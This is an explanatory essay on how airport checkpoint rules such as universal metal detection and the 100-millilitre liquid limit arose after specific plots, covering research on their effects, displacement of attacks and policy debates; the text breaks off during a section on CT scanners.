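# Airport screening rules made after each attack plot, and the problem of patching against attackers who adapt

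## What a checkpoint rule is and how one is made

Airport security screening is the inspection of passengers and their cabin bags before they board an aircraft. A checkpoint rule is a requirement they must meet before entering the secure part of an airport. American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in the early 1970s, after a run of hijackings. Many of the best-known rules were made in response to a single attack or plot. Passengers later had to take off their shoes, for example, because Richard Reid had tried to set off explosives in his footwear in 2001. The United States dropped that rule only in 2025, according to The Indian Express' *US Airport Security*. Before September 2001, past events such as the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 shaped American aviation security more than any full evaluation of the risks did, according to the Congressional Research Service's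 *National Aviation Security Policy, Strategy, and Mode-Specific Plans*.

Engineers call a fix aimed at one known method of attack a patch. The word fits airport rules as well as software and the safeguards on AI chatbots. In all three, attackers can study the patch and try something else.

### The checkpoint, step by step

American checkpoints are well documented, and airports elsewhere use much the same equipment. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created in November 2001, runs passenger screening in the United States.

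An officer first checks the passenger's identity. The officer's document reader confirms that the identity card or passport is genuine and displays the passenger's flight details and pre-screening status (TSA, 2024). A newer model also has a camera, and passengers may agree to be photographed for comparison with the document. Since February 2026, travellers without acceptable identification have been able to pay $45 for another kind of identity check (Miami International Airport, *TSA fee option for travelers without REAL ID begins February 1*, 2026). None of these steps checks what the passenger is carrying.

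The cabin bag meanwhile goes through an X-ray machine, and an officer checks the image for weapons or bomb parts. Older machines produce a flat image. CT (computed tomography) scanners, similar to those used in hospitals, produce a three-dimensional image that the officer can rotate on a screen. AARP, the American association for older people, reported that the TSA hoped these scanners would reduce hand searches. With either machine, an officer opens the bag if something in the image looks suspicious.

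Passengers walk through a metal detector or a body scanner. The metal detector detects only metal. The Congressional Research Service's *Airport Passenger Screening* (2009) described a checkpoint that had changed little since the early 1970s, where officers did not routinely check passengers for explosives. The body scanner, which the TSA calls advanced imaging technology, images objects under clothing whether or not they contain metal. The TSA's *Traveler's Guide* called it "highly effective". Software marks the position of a possible threat on a generic outline of a person, according to the TSA's *Travel Tips*, so an officer still has to find out what the object is.

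The trace swab test detects residues of explosives, so a knife would not set it off. An officer rubs a swab over a bag or another object and puts it in a machine that analyses it. Some checkpoints also have a bottle scanner to tell liquid explosives from harmless liquids, which the TSA uses mainly on medical liquids above the size limit.

The pat-down comes last. It is a hand search over clothing that may run from head to feet. Officers use it after an alarm, on passengers they pick unpredictably, and on those who decline the body scanner, according to the TSA's *Security Screening*. It can find any object an officer can feel, whatever the material, but it takes time and intrudes on privacy. The TSA's *What to Know Before You Go* told travellers that the vast majority of them would never have one.

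A checkpoint's everyday performance depends as much on its staff as on its machines. Government investigators measure it with covert tests, in which they try to carry a simulated threat through a checkpoint. The TSA has run a national programme of these tests since September 2002. Its inspectors told auditors that officers miss objects because of equipment limits, gaps in training, weak procedures or a failure to follow good ones, and that a single miss can have several causes.

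### How a rule changes

Much of what happens at an American checkpoint follows a manual, the TSA's standard operating procedures. The agency had issued 25 versions by April 2007, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, described how it revises the manual in *Aviation Security* (2007). Normally, staff draft a change, circulate it to other divisions and, if they see a need, test it at a few airports. The heads of several divisions then comment, and a senior official decides.

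Between April and December 2005, the TSA considered 92 proposals for changing how it screened passengers and bags, and adopted 48. Few of the proposals had anything to do with a plot. GAO traced 14 of the 92 to threats and known weaknesses, 36 to experience at airports and 29 to passengers' complaints. For instance, some passengers had complained that a booth that tested them for explosives blew their hair into their eyes.

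After a plot, officials shorten the process. In August 2006, after a plot to bomb airliners with liquid explosives, the leaders of the TSA and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, chose the response themselves, with some input from field staff, the industry and other agencies. They had changed the screening procedure four times by late November. When the TSA reviewed its first week of decisions, it found that nobody had formally recorded the options considered or the reasons for choosing among them.

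The manual binds the TSA's own officers. To bind airlines and airports, the agency issues security directives, which they then enforce on passengers. In a case about face masks, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2021), described directives that required airports and airlines to tell passengers about the mask rule, turn away anyone who refused to comply, and report the refusal to the TSA.

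American agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and take comments before they adopt it. The U.S. Code's *Transportation Security Administration* section exempts the TSA when its head determines that transport security requires a regulation or directive immediately. The agency then does not need approval from the Secretary of Homeland Security either, and no executive order on cost-benefit analysis can delay the measure. The measure lapses after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board, a panel of senior officials from several departments, ratifies it. The Federal Aviation Administration, which oversaw airline security before 2001, has a similar power under the U.S. Code to issue emergency safety orders with or without notice.

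Railroad companies have challenged how long such an emergency can last. The TSA issued a directive on railroad cybersecurity in October 2022 and has replaced it with an updated one every year since. Two railroad trade associations, ASLRRA and AAR (2024), argued that the agency should use its emergency power narrowly, in response to a discrete event. The Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected that view in 2025 in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration*. The judges noted that the national emergency declared in September 2001 was still in force, and they read the statute's duty to weigh costs against security as covering regulations but not directives. They added that directives are probably the wrong tool for a permanent and elaborate programme. The case concerned trains, but the TSA's emergency power over airports comes from the same clause.

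The European Commission, the European Union's executive, makes the common rules for member countries. Its restrictions on liquids took effect on 6 November 2006, less than three months after the plot came to light, according to a paper by ACI, the airports' trade association.

Rules then spread through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency. Its security standards form Annex 17 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which its Council first adopted in March 1974. Under the normal process, described in the foreword to ICAO's *Annex 17*, member states comment on drafts, the Council adopts the text, and ICAO asks each state to report where its own practice differs. ICAO also has quicker tools, including a fast-track amendment and the State Letter, a written recommendation to governments. The Council held a special meeting on 17 August 2006, a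 week after the United States had banned liquids from the cabin. By December it had adopted interim guidelines, as UN News' *UN issues guidelines to thwart terrorists from blowing up planes* (2006) reported, and ICAO urged states to apply them by the end of March 2007.

### Why repeal takes longer

The head of the TSA can rescind an emergency directive at any time, so lifting one is formally no harder than issuing it. Emergency rules can still last for years. In Britain, Heathrow kept its 100-millilitre limit on liquids until January 2026, nearly twenty years after the plot, according to The Points Guy's *London's Heathrow Airport ends carry-on liquids restrictions*.

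Part of the reason is that officials can impose a rule on evidence of a credible threat, but to lift it they need some assurance that another defence now protects against that threat. This often means a machine that somebody has to develop, test, buy and install across many airports. The European Commission's *Liquids, aerosols and gels* describes the EU's limit as a temporary restriction, to last until suitable screening technology was readily available. The Commission planned to lift it in phases after operational trials, and each further legal step needed the agreement of a committee of member states and scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council.

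Officials also risk blame when they relax a rule. In December 2005 the TSA allowed small scissors and tools back into the cabin because it wanted officers to spend their time looking for explosives. Some in the industry objected that the change put flight crews at risk. Congress called the agency's head to testify and ordered GAO to study the effects. GAO found little evidence for the TSA's reasoning. Officers had confiscated about 1.8 million sharp objects in six months, but GAO calculated that the searches took each officer only about a minute a day. GAO also found that the TSA had gathered no data on whether three stricter search procedures it was trying out in the same period would detect more.

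The current statute does not require full public rule-making for long-standing emergency measures. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2009 would have required it for any emergency measure that stayed in force for more than 180 days. The Department of Homeland Security's *Recommendation Regarding Emergency Action in Aviation* appeared in April 2024 alongside a notice that the Oversight Board had ratified two pipeline directives from a series begun in 2021.

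Some rules do end quickly. After explosions destroyed two Russian airliners in August 2004, the TSA introduced a more invasive pat-down of the torso in September. Passengers complained, the agency reviewed its threat information, and by December it had switched to a lighter, more targeted search. That change didn't require new machines or an agreement with a foreign government.

### Patches, adaptive attackers and displacement

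The 2004 pat-down is an example of a patch. Investigators believed that the bombers had hidden explosives under their clothes, so officers checked more closely for items under passengers' clothes. A patch cycle is the sequence of attack, patch, new attack and new patch. For example, one man hid explosives in his shoes and airports began inspecting shoes, then another hid them in his underwear and airports bought body scanners. The order of events does not by itself prove that the first patch caused the second attack.

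An adaptive attacker observes the defence and changes method in response. In August 2005, TSA analysts wrote that terrorists would probably look for new ways past American screening. Other threat reports indicated that terrorists rely on security measures being routine when they plan. The agency therefore had officers select some passengers at random for extra searches, so that a plotter who had watched the checkpoint could not be sure what to expect.

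Displacement is the shift of attacks to another method, target or place after defenders have made one harder. For example, a burglar who sees a new lock may try the house next door. The lock can still be useful, because the second choice may be more difficult for the burglar or less damaging to the victim. But when displacement occurs, a fall in one kind of attack overstates what the defence achieved.

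A specific measure, such as shoe removal, blocks one method of attack, while a general measure works against many. A locked cockpit door keeps out a hijacker whatever weapon he has, and intelligence work can stop a plot before anyone reaches the airport. Governments use both kinds together. The TSA's *Aviation Security* lists air marshals and dog teams alongside test strips for liquid explosives.

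General measures cover more threats, but it is harder to tell whether they work. A covert test can show whether officers catch a particular object, but no comparable test counts the plotters who gave up, and TSA officials told GAO that deterrence was difficult to assess. GAO raised a related problem with a programme in which officers watched passengers for suspicious behaviour. The TSA had counted the prohibited items found on passengers the officers picked out, but had no figures for everyone else, so it could not tell whether the officers were choosing better than chance.

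### Four questions for each case

The history of each checkpoint rule turns on the same four questions.

1. *Was the method known before the attack?* If the authorities had already seen it, they had a chance to act earlier, and the delay needs explaining.
2. *How narrow was the rule?* A ban on one object leaves an attacker more alternatives than a search for any explosive.
3. *What did attackers do next?* The record here is the weakest, because abandoned plots rarely come to light and a new method may have nothing to do with the old rule.
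4. *Was the rule ever lifted?* If so, the reason matters. A rule that goes because a better machine has replaced it is a different case from one that officials drop because passengers will no longer put up with it.

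## Metal detectors after the hijackings of 1968 to 1972

From 5 January 1973, airlines in the United States had to check every passenger and cabin bag electronically for weapons. Hijackings had been common enough before the rule that researchers could measure the drop afterwards, but the bomb plots that led to later checkpoint rules were too rare to measure a similar effect.

The authorities already knew of the method. The first recorded hijacking of an American airliner took place on 1 May 1961, on a flight from Miami to Key West that ended in Cuba. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (1978), the economist William Landes counted 143 hijackings of American airliners up to September 1976, including failed attempts. The table gives his totals and the yearly averages calculated from them.

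| Period | US airliners | Per year | Airliners elsewhere | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 to 1967 | 8 | 1.1 | 19 | 2.7 |
| 1968 to 1972 | 124 | 24.8 | 174 | 34.8 |
| 1973 to September 1976 | 11 | 2.9 | 56 | 14.9 |

Only one of the 11 American hijackings in the last period happened in 1973. Counts for single years vary a little with the definition. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) counted flights that left American airports, including private planes, and found 20 attempts in 1968, 39 in 1969 and two in 1973. *The Security Fixation*, a 1974 opinion piece, put the figure for 1972 at 35, so hijacking was still close to its peak when the rule came in.

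### From selected passengers to everyone

The equipment was several years old by then. In February 1969 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a task force on hijacking. *Task force deterrence of air piracy* (Reighard and Dailey, 1978) describes the task force's screening system, which combined a behavioural profile of the typical hijacker with a magnetometer, a kind of metal detector. Three large airlines adopted the system in October 1969, using the detector only on passengers who fitted the profile. The airlines and the FAA tried to keep the profile secret, but some of its dozen or so traits got into print, including buying a one-way ticket and paying in cash.

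In September 1970 President Nixon ordered airlines to deploy surveillance equipment at "all appropriate airports", according to a history by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Armed air marshals began flying on some routes later that year, and their number peaked at about 1,200. In February 1972 the FAA told airlines to screen all passengers, but it let them choose among the profile, a metal detector, an identity check and a physical search, so an airline could comply without using a metal detector. In August the agency added that anyone who fitted the profile had to be searched before boarding.

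Meanwhile the hijackers' aims had changed. The share trying to reach Cuba fell from 96 per cent in 1969 to 25 per cent in 1972, and more of them wanted money. In November 1971 a man using the name D. B. Cooper parachuted out of an airliner with $200,000, and the police never found him. Seventeen others tried the same thing and failed. On 10 November 1972, three hijackers took over a Southern Airways jet, demanded $2 million and had the crew fly to Havana. Dugan and colleagues classed that hijacking as terrorism, extortion and transport to Cuba.

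The order to screen everyone took effect eight weeks later. The journalist Brendan Koerner, in *The Year of the Skyjacker*, argued that the hijackers of 1972 were so reckless and demanded so much that the airlines and the government had no choice. The head of the FAA, John Shaffer, said that "the place to stop hijackers is at the aircraft's boarding gate". Most Americans seem to have agreed. *The Security Fixation* expressed unease about searching everybody but reported no significant protests when the machines appeared.

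### Separating the rule from the trend

A fall in hijackings after the rule does not prove that the rule caused it, since the number might have been falling anyway. Researchers address this with an interrupted time series. They fit an equation to the counts from before the rule, extend it past the rule's date, and compare this forecast with the actual counts.

Suppose attacks fell from 50 a year to 40 and then to 30 before a rule took effect. On that trend, 20 attacks would be expected the next year even without the rule, so a count of 20 would be no evidence that the rule worked. If there were only five attacks, the rule might have prevented 15. The method works only if nothing else changed at the same time, so careful researchers also look for a comparison group that the rule did not affect.

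Landes used a version of this method. Using quarterly figures up to the end of 1972, he estimated how the number of hijackings changed with the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of sentences. He then forecast hijackings for 1973 to 1976 as if universal screening had never begun and the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level. In his summary, he estimated that there would have been between 41 and 67 more hijackings than the 11 that took place. His detailed estimates, which he used to calculate costs, range from 41 to 60.

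A rougher check is to compare the United States with other countries, where hijackings per year fell by about 57 per cent after 1972. If American hijackings had fallen by the same proportion, there would have been about 40 by September 1976. By this estimate, the American measures prevented about 29 hijackings, fewer than Landes's lowest estimate. But foreign airports were also installing metal detectors in these years, so the comparison probably understates the effect of screening.

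Landes called the costs enormous. Screening added about $194 million to security spending over the period, in 1974 dollars, after subtracting savings on air marshals. That comes to between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking prevented. The lower figure applies if screening caused the entire fall in hijackings, and the higher if an agreement with Cuba caused part of it. Neither figure includes the time passengers spent in queues.

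He also calculated how harmful a hijacking would have to be to justify the cost of screening. Screening added about 26 cents per passenger, which a risk-neutral passenger would pay only if being hijacked did the equivalent of $76,718 to $219,221 of harm. That is a high estimate of the harm from being diverted to Havana, but a very low one if the hijacker intends to kill everyone on board.

### What else changed that winter

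The United States and Cuba agreed in February 1973 that each would return hijackers or put them on trial. The FAA required police officers at every checkpoint the same month. These two measures and the screening rule all came within about six weeks, too close together to separate their effects in a time series. Dugan and colleagues tested all three as a single change, which they labelled "metal detectors."

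Landes thought the Cuban agreement played a small part because three-quarters of hijackers were no longer heading for Cuba by 1972. Some of that decline came from Cuba's earlier decision, in October 1970, to make hijacking a crime. Dugan and colleagues found that attempts to divert flights there became less frequent after that.

Judges had also become harsher. Hijackers sentenced between 1972 and 1974 got almost 30 years on average, although Congress had not changed the penalty since 1961. Landes found that longer sentences were associated with fewer hijackings. His equation controlled for sentence length, so his estimate of screening's effect should not include the effect of longer sentences.

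Hijacking may also have been a fad that was already passing. Landes tested this idea by using the number of foreign hijackings to measure the crime's popularity. He calculated that halving that number between 1968 and 1972 would have meant 19 to 23 fewer American hijackings, compared with 68 to 78 fewer if the chance of capture had risen from its average of 45 per cent to 80 per cent.

Landes's test has a weakness. Robert Holden found in 1986, as summarised by Dugan and colleagues, that successful hijackings in the United States led to more attempts there, but that foreign ones did not. If so, foreign hijackings are a poor measure of the American fad. Each successful extortion hijacking was followed by two more attempts on average, with a median delay of 44 days. Failed hijackings had no such effect. Since all of Cooper's imitators had failed, that kind of hijacking may well have been dying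 out before January 1973, as Landes himself thought.

On the other hand, if hijackers were imitating each other, a rule that prevented one hijacking would also prevent others it would have inspired. Attempts also fell from around 35 in 1972 to one or two in 1973, which seems too fast for a passing fad. The measures introduced that winter probably caused most of the drop, though nobody can say exactly how much was due to the metal detectors alone.

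### Which hijackers gave up

Dugan and colleagues studied the time between hijackings instead of yearly totals. Using 826 attempts worldwide between 1947 and 1985, they tested whether the wait for the next attempt grew longer once a measure was in force. Their model estimates the hazard, the chance of a new attempt at any given moment.

After the measures of early 1973, the hazard of hijacking fell by about 80 per cent for flights from American airports and by about 48 per cent for flights from elsewhere. The estimated chance that a hijacking would succeed also dropped, from 30 per cent to 5 per cent, on flights from American airports. The fall in other countries is harder to interpret because it could reflect the spread of metal detectors or the fading of a worldwide fad for hijacking.

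The looser rule of February 1972 did not reduce hijacking attempts on American flights. Dugan and colleagues suggested that would-be hijackers were more likely to notice a metal detector than a change in how airlines screened people. Another likely reason is that a hijacker who did not fit the profile could hope to avoid a search under the earlier rule but not under the later one.

The researchers also separated terrorists, meaning hijackers with political or social demands, from everyone else. The hazard fell by about 63 per cent for non-terrorists, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The estimated fall for terrorists was about 47 per cent, but it was based on only 123 cases and was too imprecise to rule out no change. The researchers acknowledged that the difference between the two groups could also be due to chance. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, so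 most started at airports that got metal detectors at other dates. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that terrorists ignored the new checks.

After the initial fall, hijacking attempts on flights from American airports rose again, to 20 in 1980 and 21 in 1983, while universal screening was still in place. They later almost disappeared, and there were none between 1992 and 1999.

### Whether attacks moved elsewhere

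Hijackers who only wanted a free flight to Cuba had little reason to kidnap a diplomat instead when metal detectors made hijacking harder. Organised groups with political demands had more alternatives, so the detectors may well have pushed them towards other kinds of attack.

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, by the economists Enders and Sandler (1993), used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 on several kinds of international terrorist attack. It combined an interrupted time series with vector autoregression, which predicts each kind of attack from the recent numbers of all the kinds and so can detect when one falls as another rises. The paper reported that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but that kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, increased. In the University of Alabama's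 *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders compared terrorist groups to businesses, saying that when one kind of attack requires more resources, they switch to a similar one.

The two had reached a similar result earlier with Jon Cauley. *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased other hostage-taking, while international agreements had no measurable effect. In another paper, Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared metal detectors with stronger embassy security, tougher American laws and the 1986 air strike on Libya, and found that metal detectors were the most successful.

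Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven that evaluated a counter-terrorism measure with moderate rigour, five of them on airport screening. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, the pooled results showed that screening was associated with about 6.25 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined change was not statistically significant.

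The evidence does not establish that screening replaced hijackings with kidnappings one for one. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they largely reanalyze the same events. If kidnapping was growing in the 1970s for other reasons, a before-and-after comparison could also mistake that growth for displacement. Even where the total shows no significant change, noisy data may hide a real rise or fall.

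Counting incidents also leaves out how much harm each one does. In an article by the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when terrorists bypassed protected buildings and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents, but the harm to people was greater.

In *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, Hsu and Apel (2015) studied terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before metal detectors arrived, since these were the groups most likely to switch. Some of the changes in the groups' methods, targets and weapons fitted displacement. Others fitted what criminologists call a diffusion of benefits, in which attacks also fall where the new measure offers no protection, so displacement is not automatic. The 1973 rule sharply reduced hijacking, and part of the terrorist threat probably moved to hostage-taking on the ground, but whether the total number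 of attacks fell remains unsettled.

### Why suicide attackers are different

Most of the hijackers in these studies hoped to survive and either reach Havana or escape with ransom money. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), which reviews the field, distinguishes between defensive measures that increase what an attacker stands to lose and those that make an attack less likely to succeed. Prison and extradition are measures of the first kind for a hijacker who wants to get away, but they hardly matter to one who intends to die.

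Mentally ill hijackers seem to have been deterred about as much as the rest, although the numbers are very small. In Landes's data, courts sent 15 of the 60 captured hijackers to mental institutions before 1973 and two of the 12 afterwards.

A checkpoint can still deter a suicide attacker if he expects it to find his weapon. The group behind him also stands to lose a recruit and months of preparation if the attack fails. But this deterrence works only against weapons the checkpoint can detect, and a metal detector will not find an explosive that contains no metal. A group that knows this has a reason to change weapons and keep the same target.

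Suicide attacks on airliners are also too rare to study with the methods that worked for the hijackings of the 1970s. A fall from 25 hijacking attempts a year to three is easy to see in the data. But if suicide attacks came at random about once every five years, about one decade in seven would pass without one, even if a new rule had done nothing.

The old records also measure the wrong thing. The FAA counted a hijacking as successful if the hijackers reached their destination and were not immediately killed or arrested. Dugan and colleagues pointed out that the hijackings of 11 September 2001 would count as failures by that definition.

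## Liquid limits after the 2006 transatlantic plot

Since late 2006, most of the world's airports have limited carry-on liquids to containers of no more than 100 millilitres, packed together in one clear bag. Governments made this rule after British police uncovered a plot to destroy airliners over the Atlantic with explosives disguised as soft drinks. A liquid bomb had already killed an airline passenger almost 12 years earlier.

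### The earlier warnings

On 11 December 1994 a bomb exploded on Philippine Airlines Flight 434, which was flying from Manila to Tokyo via Cebu. It killed one passenger, Haruki Ikegami, and injured ten other people, but the pilots landed the damaged plane. Ramzi Yousef, who had also organised the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, had planted the device as a test for a much larger attack and got off at Cebu.

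That attack, known as the Bojinka plot, was meant to destroy 12 airliners bound for the United States, according to Blogger Bob (2010), a writer on the TSA's blog. The charges in *United States v. Yousef* describe the targets as American airliners on East Asian routes. The plot failed in January 1995 after a fire in Manila, rather than airport screening, exposed it. Firefighters brought in the police, who found bomb parts and a laptop with notes on the plan, according to Casebriefs' *United States v. Yousef*. An American jury later convicted Yousef and two accomplices.

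In an even earlier case, North Korean agents used a liquid explosive to destroy a Korean Air flight in November 1987, killing all 115 people on board. Ed Kittel, the head of the TSA's explosives division, cited the bombing in an interview for *Science Behind 3-1-1* (Lynn, 2008), another post on the agency's blog.

When the London plot came to light, the chemist Nick Turro told Scientific American, "It was known that you could do this" (*Liquid Explosives Linked to Terror Plot*). American officials knew it too. According to The Chertoff Group's *Twenty Years Later* (2026), Lee Kair, who ran the TSA's operation at Orlando airport, had put together a course on homemade bombs for the agency's officers earlier in 2006, and one module covered liquids. Michael Chertoff, the US homeland security secretary at the time of the plot, co-founded the consultancy, so its account gives the view of officials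 who made the rule.

Kip Hawley, who headed the TSA from 2005 to 2009, argued in an interview with the security expert Bruce Schneier that the London explosive was a different problem from Yousef's (*Conversation with Kip Hawley, TSA Administrator (Part 1)*, 2007). The TSA already trained its officers on Yousef's formula and tested them on it, Hawley said, but the London group had designed its explosive to get past the equipment and procedures of the time.

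The London bombs' new formula explains why the existing checks might have missed them, but not why there had been no limit on liquids at all. Ordinary X-ray machines could not reliably tell explosive liquids from harmless ones in 1995 either. A more likely reason for the lack of a limit is that officers had no quick way to test a bottle, and a limit would have burdened every air traveller to stop something attackers had rarely tried.

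### How the police stopped the London plot

Rashid Rauf, a British citizen in Pakistan, directed the plot, and Abdulla Ahmed Ali led the group in London. British officers became suspicious of Ali because of the people he met in Pakistan. They secretly searched his luggage when he flew home, according to Steve Hersem, a former CIA official quoted in Mental Floss' *The Real Reason You Can’t Bring Water Bottles Through Airport Security*. MI5, the domestic security service, then hid cameras and microphones in a flat the group used. Investigators watched the men prepare their materials and identified others involved. Hersem said the plan could have led to attacks on seven flights to North America.

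Police arrested 24 people on the night of 9 August 2006. British officials had wanted to wait until they were sure they had enough evidence for a trial. Chertoff later described the stress of weighing the danger of moving too early against the danger of moving too late.

How close the group came to attacking is still debatable. John Pistole, who was deputy director of the FBI in 2006 and became head of the TSA in 2010, wrote in a defence of the liquids rule that the plotters would very probably have killed hundreds of people "that day" (TSA, 2010). But a British official told American reporters shortly after the arrests that the suspects had not yet bought tickets and that some had no passports. That makes an attack on 10 August itself unlikely, though it doesn't mean the plot was harmless. Kittel said that American, British and other European laboratories had all tested the group's explosive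 and found that it worked.

The defendants said they had planned a publicity stunt and did not mean to kill anyone. At the first trial, in 2008, the jury convicted Ali and two others of conspiracy to murder but could not agree on whether they had planned to attack aircraft. A second jury decided in 2009 that they had, and the three men received life sentences. The Chertoff Group counts ten convictions in all. Rauf never stood trial, and American officials believe a drone strike killed him in November 2008.

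The main suspects were in custody before any airport changed its rules. According to The Chertoff Group, the emergency measures targeted other cells that the police might not have found.

### From a total ban to 100 millilitres

Late on 9 August, TSA officials phoned the heads of US airlines and airports to say that passengers could not take liquids into the cabin from the next morning. The agency's managers at 450 airports called in extra staff and put waste bins at the checkpoints, and some had signs printed at copy shops. The ban took effect at 4 a.m. and also covered gels, so passengers had to give up toothpaste and sunscreen.

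Britain went further, allowing passengers to take little more than a purse or wallet into the cabin. On transatlantic flights they could not take a pen, because ink is a liquid. Mothers could bring milk for a baby if they tasted it in front of security staff. These details come from *Airport security rules*, an article by Calder, the travel correspondent of *The Independent*, who once worked as a security officer at Gatwick airport.

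All the banned items had to go into the hold. Heathrow's baggage system could not handle two or three times the usual number of bags, and the airport almost came to a standstill. About 20,000 suitcases there were separated from their owners, according to the Israeli news site Ynet's *ההקלות בבידוק הביטחוני בנמלי התעופה בארה"ב* (2026). American airports cancelled no flights on the first day, but their baggage systems also came under strain in the following weeks. Kittel called the total ban "virtually unenforceable in the long-term".

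On 10 August, government laboratories in the United States and other countries began testing whether some amount of liquid posed little risk. On 26 September the TSA announced the resulting rule, which it called 3-1-1: containers of up to three ounces, in one clear one-quart bag (a little under a litre), with one bag per passenger. Britain and the European Union adopted a similar rule in November.

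The European limit was 100 ml, about 3.4 ounces. The TSA raised its own limit to match but left "3-1-1" on its signs, as TSA's *The Path Forward on Liquids* (2008) explained, and officers at some airports had to be reminded to allow the slightly larger bottles. ICAO's guidelines of December 2006 spread the limit further, and by February 2008 more than 80 countries had adopted it, according to Hawley.

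### Why 100 millilitres and one bag

Hawley gave his fullest public explanation of the rule in February 2008, in a reply to a technology journalist that the TSA (2008) posted on its blog. He wanted to make an attack so complicated that an intelligent enemy would see it was likely to fail. He did not claim that the rule made a liquid bomb impossible.

The limit on container size was meant to keep a finished bomb off the aircraft. Hawley said that a 100 ml container reduces the force of an explosion and may prevent one. The limit also means that officers don't have to work out what is in a bottle. They can easily see how big it is, but can't tell by looking whether a bottle labelled "shampoo" contains shampoo. A large bottle therefore breaks the rule even if it is nearly empty. Kittel said the rule concerns the container and its ability to hold an explosive, not the original contents.

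The bag limits the total amount of liquid each passenger can carry, so nobody has to count bottles. Hawley gave two further reasons for using a bag. Liquid explosives give off vapour even through sealed bottles, and the vapour collects in the bag, where a detector can pick it up. Taking the liquids out also reduces clutter in the rest of the luggage, which makes its X-ray image clearer.

The 100 ml limit was a compromise between the risk of an explosion and the difficulty of running airports without hand luggage. A permanent ban on liquids would have been simpler, but it would have sent many more suitcases into the hold, and Hawley said the TSA tried to prohibit as little as security allowed. Some chemists thought that even a small quantity could be dangerous, and one told Scientific American that a few ounces might seriously damage an aircraft. The laboratories reached a more reassuring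 conclusion, but they did not publish their results, so outsiders cannot check how much liquid is dangerous.

### Two objections to the limit

The best-known objection to the limits is that several passengers could each bring a bag of small bottles and combine the contents after the checkpoint. Schneier raised this with Hawley in 2007, and Hawley answered that explosives research had shown that combining liquids this way was "not a viable option".

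In 2008 Hawley said that making the explosive was much harder than pouring several bottles together. A national laboratory with expert staff and the best equipment had needed several tries to get a test mixture even to ignite. An attacker, he said, would have to do the same work undisturbed in an airport or on an aircraft. The group would also have to send someone skilled through the checkpoint, and the authorities find bomb-makers easier to identify than couriers with no record. He recalled that the shoe bomber, Richard Reid, had failed to set off a device that was already complete.

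Other officials agreed with him. Pistole wrote in 2010 that experts considered it nearly impossible to make a working bomb on an aircraft by combining small amounts. Kittel said there was no sign that the London group had meant to do so, since they planned to prepare the liquid before leaving for the airport.

These are good reasons to think that pooling would usually fail, but they all come from officials with access to classified tests, several of whom were defending their own rule. The officials also differ in how certain they sound. If pooling could never work, there would be little need to limit each passenger to one bag. Hawley's 2008 account is easier to accept because he claimed only that the rule made success less likely, and he listed other defences, such as dog teams and undercover officers, that would remain if it failed.

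Schneier's second objection was that passengers face no penalty for bringing an oversized bottle. Someone who brings a gun to a checkpoint will face the police, but screeners just throw the bottle away and let the passenger through. An attacker could therefore keep trying until a screener missed a bottle.

If officers find nine out of ten forbidden bottles, an attacker who is arrested after the first failure has a one in ten chance of success. An attacker who can try again after each failure has about a 52 per cent chance of getting through at least once in seven attempts, if the attempts are independent.

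Hawley replied that the attempts are not independent, because officers may question a passenger who seems suspicious or search the rest of his luggage. He said that if they throw the bottle away, they have decided the passenger is not a threat. But that decision is hard to make well, because officers see so many forgotten water bottles that an attacker's would not stand out. In 2007, they also tested only some of the liquids they found in bags. The rule was better at keeping large bottles off aircraft than at identifying potential attackers.

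The limit also did not address solid explosives, and governments dealt with powders separately years later. The man who hid explosives in his underwear in December 2009 was not necessarily reacting to the limit, since solid explosives had been an option before it. No passenger is publicly known to have brought down an airliner with a liquid bomb since 2006, but such attacks were so rare before the rule that this is only weak evidence that it worked. Hawley warned that concentrating on one threat could create an opening somewhere else.

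### Medicine, baby food and hand sanitiser

The American and European rules both exempted medicine and baby food, which some passengers need in larger amounts. According to the European Commission, the European rule also exempted liquids for special diets and duty-free goods. Shops had to seal duty-free bottles in a tamper-evident bag with the receipt inside, so that officers at a connecting airport could see that nobody had opened them.

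Medical liquids were exempt from the size limit but could be as dangerous as any others, and Schneier pointed out that large bottles of contact lens solution were a gap in the rule. The TSA responded by checking exempt liquids individually. Passengers had to show them to an officer, who could use a test strip or a hand-held detector that works through a sealed bottle. In November 2008 the agency began sending people with oversized medical liquids to separate lanes for families and passengers with special needs (TSA, *Family/Special Needs Lanes Coming to All Airports in Time for Thanksgiving Travel*, 2008).

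Soon after the rule came in, officers could tell some dangerous liquids from harmless ones, but they could not test every bottle, which Pistole said would cause gridlock. The size limit reduced the number of liquids that needed testing to what the staff and equipment could handle.

The TSA made another exception in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. It allowed each passenger one container of hand sanitiser holding up to 12 ounces, about three and a half times the normal limit, and warned that officers would have to screen it separately. It did so because it judged that hand hygiene had become more important, not because liquid explosives had become less dangerous. Air travel collapsed soon afterwards, which gave officers more time for each passenger.

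### How CT scanners changed the problem

An ordinary X-ray machine measures how much of a beam passes through a bag. Each point in the flat image records the total absorption along one line, so it combines the liquid, the bottle and everything above and below them. A screener can usually recognise the outline of a bottle but can't tell what is in it.

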